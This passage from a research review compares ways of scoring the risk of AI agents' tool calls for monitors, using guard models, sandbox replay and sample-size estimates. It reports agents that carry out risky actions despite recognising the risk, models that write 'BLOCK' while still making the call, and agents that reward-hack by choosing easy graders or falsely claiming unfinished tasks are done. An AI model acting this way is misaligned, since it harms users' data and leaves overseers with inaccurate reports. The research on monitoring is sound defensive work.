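In another session, an agent saved a website token that is public by design, and the reference severity was 2. GPT-5.5 rated this 7 as well. If a developer sent everything rated 7 or higher to a person, using GPT-5.5's ratings would have caught the pipeline run but also raised a false alarm over the token, while using Opus 4.8's ratings would have missed the pipeline run.

Averaging the ratings of different models helped more than asking one model repeatedly, because repetition cancels random variation but leaves a model's bias in place. The average of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had a correlation of 0.91 and a mean error of 0.85. The gain is probably a little smaller on new data, since the team chose and tested the best combinations on the same trajectories. Averaging models from the same company helped less, since their errors tended to coincide.

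The models gave all these ratings after writing out some reasoning. Even with their built-in reasoning turned off, the prompt required a detailed rationale, and they typically wrote the rating 60% to 80% of the way through their output. That may be why turning off the built-in reasoning barely affected the strongest models.

### Bare labels for web and tool actions

*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,939 actions on 193 websites, which trained annotators labeled as SAFE, LOW or HIGH risk. Typing a review without submitting it is SAFE, adding an item to a cart is LOW, and posting the review or deleting an account is HIGH. The annotators carried out an action only when they couldn't otherwise tell what it would do, and could then revise the label. The labels are therefore annotators' judgments, some of them based on an observed result.

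The models also answered with labels alone. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, labelled fewer than 60% of the actions correctly and identified fewer than 60% of the HIGH-risk ones. Fine-tuning the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the dataset raised its accuracy from 37% to 80% and the share of HIGH-risk actions it identified from 20% to 76%.

A user of this system can choose only LOW or HIGH as the threshold for stopping the agent. The fine-tuned model still missed about a quarter of the HIGH-risk actions, and without a score the user can't lower the threshold slightly to catch more of them. An action can also be rated HIGH when harm is unlikely. For example, sending an email is HIGH because it can't be undone, even when the user asked for that email.

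Models can know that a kind of action is risky and still miss it in a particular case. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested this with 328 risky trajectories in which a language model simulated the tools. Nine models faced each situation in three forms:

- In the knowledge test, they read a short summary, such as that an agent deleted files on a full disk without checking whether they mattered, and said whether this was risky.
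- In the identification test, they read the full trajectory and answered the same yes-or-no question.
- In the execution test, they took over as the agent just before the risky step and chose the next actions.

The models passed more than 98% of the knowledge tests, an average of 78.2% of the identification tests and only 13.3% of the execution tests. The risk judgments are again labels without numerical scores. Every trajectory was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have passed every knowledge and identification test, and the experiment can't measure how many false alarms the models would raise. The summaries may also have made the knowledge tests easier by stating details, such as the missing check, that a reader of the full trajectory has to notice.

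The gap narrowed when a second call to GPT-4o reviewed each proposed action, using an abstract summary of the trajectory. The agent's pass rate on the execution test rose from 9.1% to 72.3%.

Newer models do better but still act on requests they should question. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna et al., 2026) tested 20 models on 1,249 situations and used a panel of models to label each response as safe or unsafe. Leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases where the agent could complete the task safely, and in 27% to 40% of cases where it could not and had to warn, ask or refuse. Models that mentioned the risk in their reasoning were more likely to act safely, but some still went ahead.

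### Token scores for tool calls

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, used a token score to study this gap between judging and acting. They asked three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters whether a proposed tool call complied with a written policy, and computed

m = log P(ALLOW) − log P(BLOCK).

This logit difference, m, determines the token score, with a lower m giving a higher score for "BLOCK". A separate measurement showed how strongly each model preferred the forbidden call over the alternatives when it had to choose an action.

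In some cases, a model's verdict was "BLOCK", but it still favoured making the call. Chen and colleagues then changed the models' activations in a direction that reliably pushed the verdict towards "BLOCK". This shifted the choice of action only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as a change aimed directly at that choice. *Mind the GAP* (2026) similarly describes models that refuse a request in writing while their tool calls carry it out. An agent's own token score for "BLOCK" is therefore a poor safeguard unless separate software uses it to stop the action. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the score was calibrated.

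Other researchers have measured how certain trained guard models are. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, trained TS-Guard, which reads an agent's history and a proposed tool call, reasons in writing and then labels the call safe, controversial or unsafe. They measured certainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

H = −sum over tokens of p × log p,

which is 0 when one token has all the probability. With two possible labels, it is 0.69 if the model gives each a probability of 0.5, and 0.06 if it gives one of them 0.99.

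The specialized guards had much lower entropy than general-purpose models. In TS-Guard, most of the reduction was at the final judgment token, while its reasoning stayed more varied. Mou and colleagues present this as a sign of more reliable judgments, but they scored only the labels and did not check whether verdicts with lower entropy were more often right. On one of their three test sets, 84.8% of TS-Guard's labels matched the annotations when controversial calls counted as unsafe. If the model were almost certain of every verdict there, its calibration error would be about 0.15. Entropy, like confidence in the predicted label, can't serve as a risk score by itself.

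TS-Guard's training may explain some of its certainty. It uses GRPO with a reward that subtracts a third of a point for each of three labels the model gets wrong. *GuardianBench* (2026), which covers robots and other physical agents, notes that such rewards for whole answers don't directly constrain the verdict's probability. It therefore adds log loss on the "Safe" and "Unsafe" labels at the verdict's position, much as TRIAGE did for hospital deaths.

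Some research tests agents' confidence against whether they succeeded at their tasks. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) includes a score that averages the probabilities of all the tokens an agent wrote during a task and converts the average into a chance of success. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools that fetch evidence made agents overconfident, while tools that check an answer kept their confidence closer to their actual success rate. Neither paper's results transfer directly to harm, because an agent can succeed at its task and still delete something it shouldn't along the way.

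### One command in two workspaces

Sometimes the text of a command doesn't contain the information a monitor needs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a standard command for removing old build files and recompiling a program. A file in the project determines what `clean` deletes, so the same command deletes the old build files in one workspace and the source code and its history in another.

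Each of the 102 dangerous tasks has a safe twin with the same request and the same command, but the program that the twin's command runs is harmless. A monitor that sees only the request and the command has to give both tasks the same score. In a set with equal numbers of dangerous and safe tasks, it can do no better than score every task 0.5. Using a token score instead of a stated score, or a better scale, can't improve on that.

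Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives a list of the changes to an approving model. Caper keeps the changes if the model allows the command and otherwise restores the earlier state. The table compares three versions of the approver, all using GPT-5.6 Luna. Without an approver, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
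|---|---|---|
| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them (four more tasks), but the approver still blocked most of the harmless twins. Wu and colleagues also tested TS-Guard on the same tasks. It blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in the same share of the twins, so it did not distinguish between the two.

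Caper's approver also states a confidence with each decision. It stated 0.98 when it blocked a script that had read a file of passwords and tried to connect to outside servers. Wu and colleagues did not test these scores for calibration. Such a test would also measure something different from a test of forecasts, because the approver already has a list of what the command did and the remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether the user wanted it.

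### Harm labels from the environment

Caper's twins show that a program can record harm without asking a judge whether an action looks dangerous. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this on a larger scale, with 716 coding tasks in isolated workspaces. Its software records every command and the resulting changes. It flags a violation when a command matches a harmful pattern defined for the task, or when the workspace changes in a forbidden way, such as a leak of sensitive data. All 13 models tested committed harmful violations in more than 54% of the tasks.

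Labels of this kind still need checking. *SABER* also counts a run as a violation if the model only recommends the unsafe action. Wu and colleagues reused 682 of the tasks after revising the rules to remove false positives. Their version combines the rules with a language model's judgment. To record only damage, the labeling rules would have to exclude recommendations and define each kind of damage in advance.

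Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, modified a text-based household game to allow cheating, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that an unfinished task was complete. At each step, they used signals from inside the model to score the risk that its next action would be a cheat. They tested these scores against labels that the game assigned based only on the action.

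The next action was a cheat in 184 steps, about 2.5% of the total. A score based on the model's activations predicted these cheats with an AUROC of 0.769. Flagging the riskiest 20% of steps would have caught 68% of them, though a filter that allows only 1% false positives would catch far fewer. For a broader label covering any bad action, activations alone reached an AUROC of 0.565, and adding entropy and facts about the situation raised it to 0.667. Wilhelm and Kao did not use a stated score or a token score for a risk label, but the same labeled steps could be used to test both.

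### The closest comparison so far

No published study seems to compare token-probability scores with verbalized scores for the same agent actions, checking both against harm that the environment recorded. Benchmarks usually require simpler judgments. *ATBench* (2026), for instance, tests whether models can label a trajectory safe or unsafe, and doesn't require a risk score.

*JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) comes closest to comparing token-probability and verbalized risk scores. JEV is a model that returns one of a fixed set of answers together with a probability for each, so its output resembles a token score. The paper compares it with four ordinary language models that wrote a risk rating from 1 to 5 with an explanation. All five models rated 5,219 finished trajectories from four collections, and a rating of 3 or more counted as unsafe.

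JEV had the highest average F1, 77.8%, compared with 74.1% for GLM-5.2, the best of the other four. But Wang and Gao used only JEV's chosen rating, not its probabilities, and did not measure calibration. Results at a single threshold also can't show which ratings rank trajectories better. On the largest collection, which tracks planted credentials as they move between tools, JEV caught 69% of the unsafe trajectories and GLM-5.2 caught 31%. The published accuracy and precision imply that JEV also flagged about 17% of the safe ones and GLM-5.2 about 2%. At a lower threshold, GLM-5.2 might have caught as many unsafe trajectories as JEV.

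### A test that could settle the question

The missing experiment needs nothing that researchers haven't already built separately. It would apply both scores to the same actions, with one prompt, and compare them with damage recorded in a sandbox:

1. Let agents work on realistic tasks in isolated workspaces, and save a copy of the workspace before each command.
2. Give each proposed command to an open model, in a prompt that names one event, such as "this command will destroy or disclose data that the user did not ask it to".
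3. Continue the prompt in two ways. After "Will this happen?", read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". After "Probability:", let the model write a number. Starting each time from the same prompt keeps one answer from influencing the other.
4. Run every command in its saved copy, whatever its scores, and record deleted and changed files, exposed secrets and attempted connections.
5. Apply rules fixed in advance to decide whether the event happened, and have people check a sample without seeing the scores.
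6. Correct both scores with the same half of the cases, and compare the raw and corrected versions on the other half.

The conditions for a fair comparison apply here too, since *Same Answer, Different Confidence* showed that the scoring context can reverse the result. The test should also include pairs like the safe twins, with each pair scored twice, once with only the command and once with the files it will run. This would show whether a monitor's errors come from poor use of the evidence or from missing evidence.

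Step 4 runs every command because no one can observe whether a blocked command would have done harm. Suppose a monitor blocks all commands that score above 0.5. The company's records then show how often the lower-scoring commands did harm, but not how often the blocked ones would have, and accuracy matters most for the blocked ones. If the monitor used the token score to decide, the records would also make that score look less useful than it is, because they leave out the harm it prevented.

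Letting people release some of the blocked commands doesn't solve this, because they choose the ones that look safest. Suppose 1,000 commands score 0.90, and 300 of them would do harm. A careful reviewer releases the 400 that look safest, and 4 of these do harm. The harm rate among the released commands is 1%, although the rate among all 1,000 is 30%. Releasing commands at random would give an unbiased estimate, but nobody would accept that on a live system.

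A sandbox like Caper's avoids the dilemma by running a command and then undoing it. However, Wu and colleagues turned off network access, so their software records an attempt to send data but not what would have followed. They also warn that a program may behave differently at another time, or detect the sandbox and wait. Running each command several times would reveal some of this variation.

### How many actions the test needs

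If the real rate of harm at a given score is p and the researchers observe n independent actions, the measured rate will lie within about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p in 95% of such experiments. To keep this margin below d, they need

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

For a harm rate of 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, n = 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005², or about 1,520 actions. Around 15 of them would do harm, and a few more or fewer would noticeably change the measured rate.

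| Real harm rate | Margin | Actions needed at that score level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 points | 6,085 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 1,521 |
| 20% | 5 points | 246 |
| 50% | 5 points | 384 |

In the backup example, 20 of the 100 deletions were harmful, a rate of 20% with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A sample of that size is enough to show that scores of 0.69 and 0.85 are far too high, but not to check a low score. If 100 actions scored 0.01 and none did harm, the real rate of harm could still be as high as 3%.

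The 1,520 actions must all have about the same score, so a test of ten score levels needs many more. Actions from one session also tend to resemble each other. If each session supplies ten actions whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the researchers need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many actions at each score level, or nearly 2,900 instead of 1,520.

The margin of error for recall at a 1% false positive rate depends on the number of harmful actions. With 100 harmful actions, a recall of 60% has a margin of about 10 percentage points. If 1% of actions are harmful, researchers need about 10,000 actions to collect 100 harmful ones. They can reduce that total by adding tasks designed to produce harmful actions, provided that these resemble the harmful actions agents take in practice. They then have to weight harmful and harmless actions to match their real proportions before measuring calibration.

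Collecting realistic actions is harder than running them. Caper's sandbox adds about 1.5 seconds for each command it undoes, so undoing 10,000 commands would add a little over four hours. The results may also hold only for the agents that produced the actions. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), the share of trials with a harmful action ranged from almost zero to nearly half across 30 models. A score that matches the harm rate for one agent could therefore be far too low for another, even with the same monitor and prompt.
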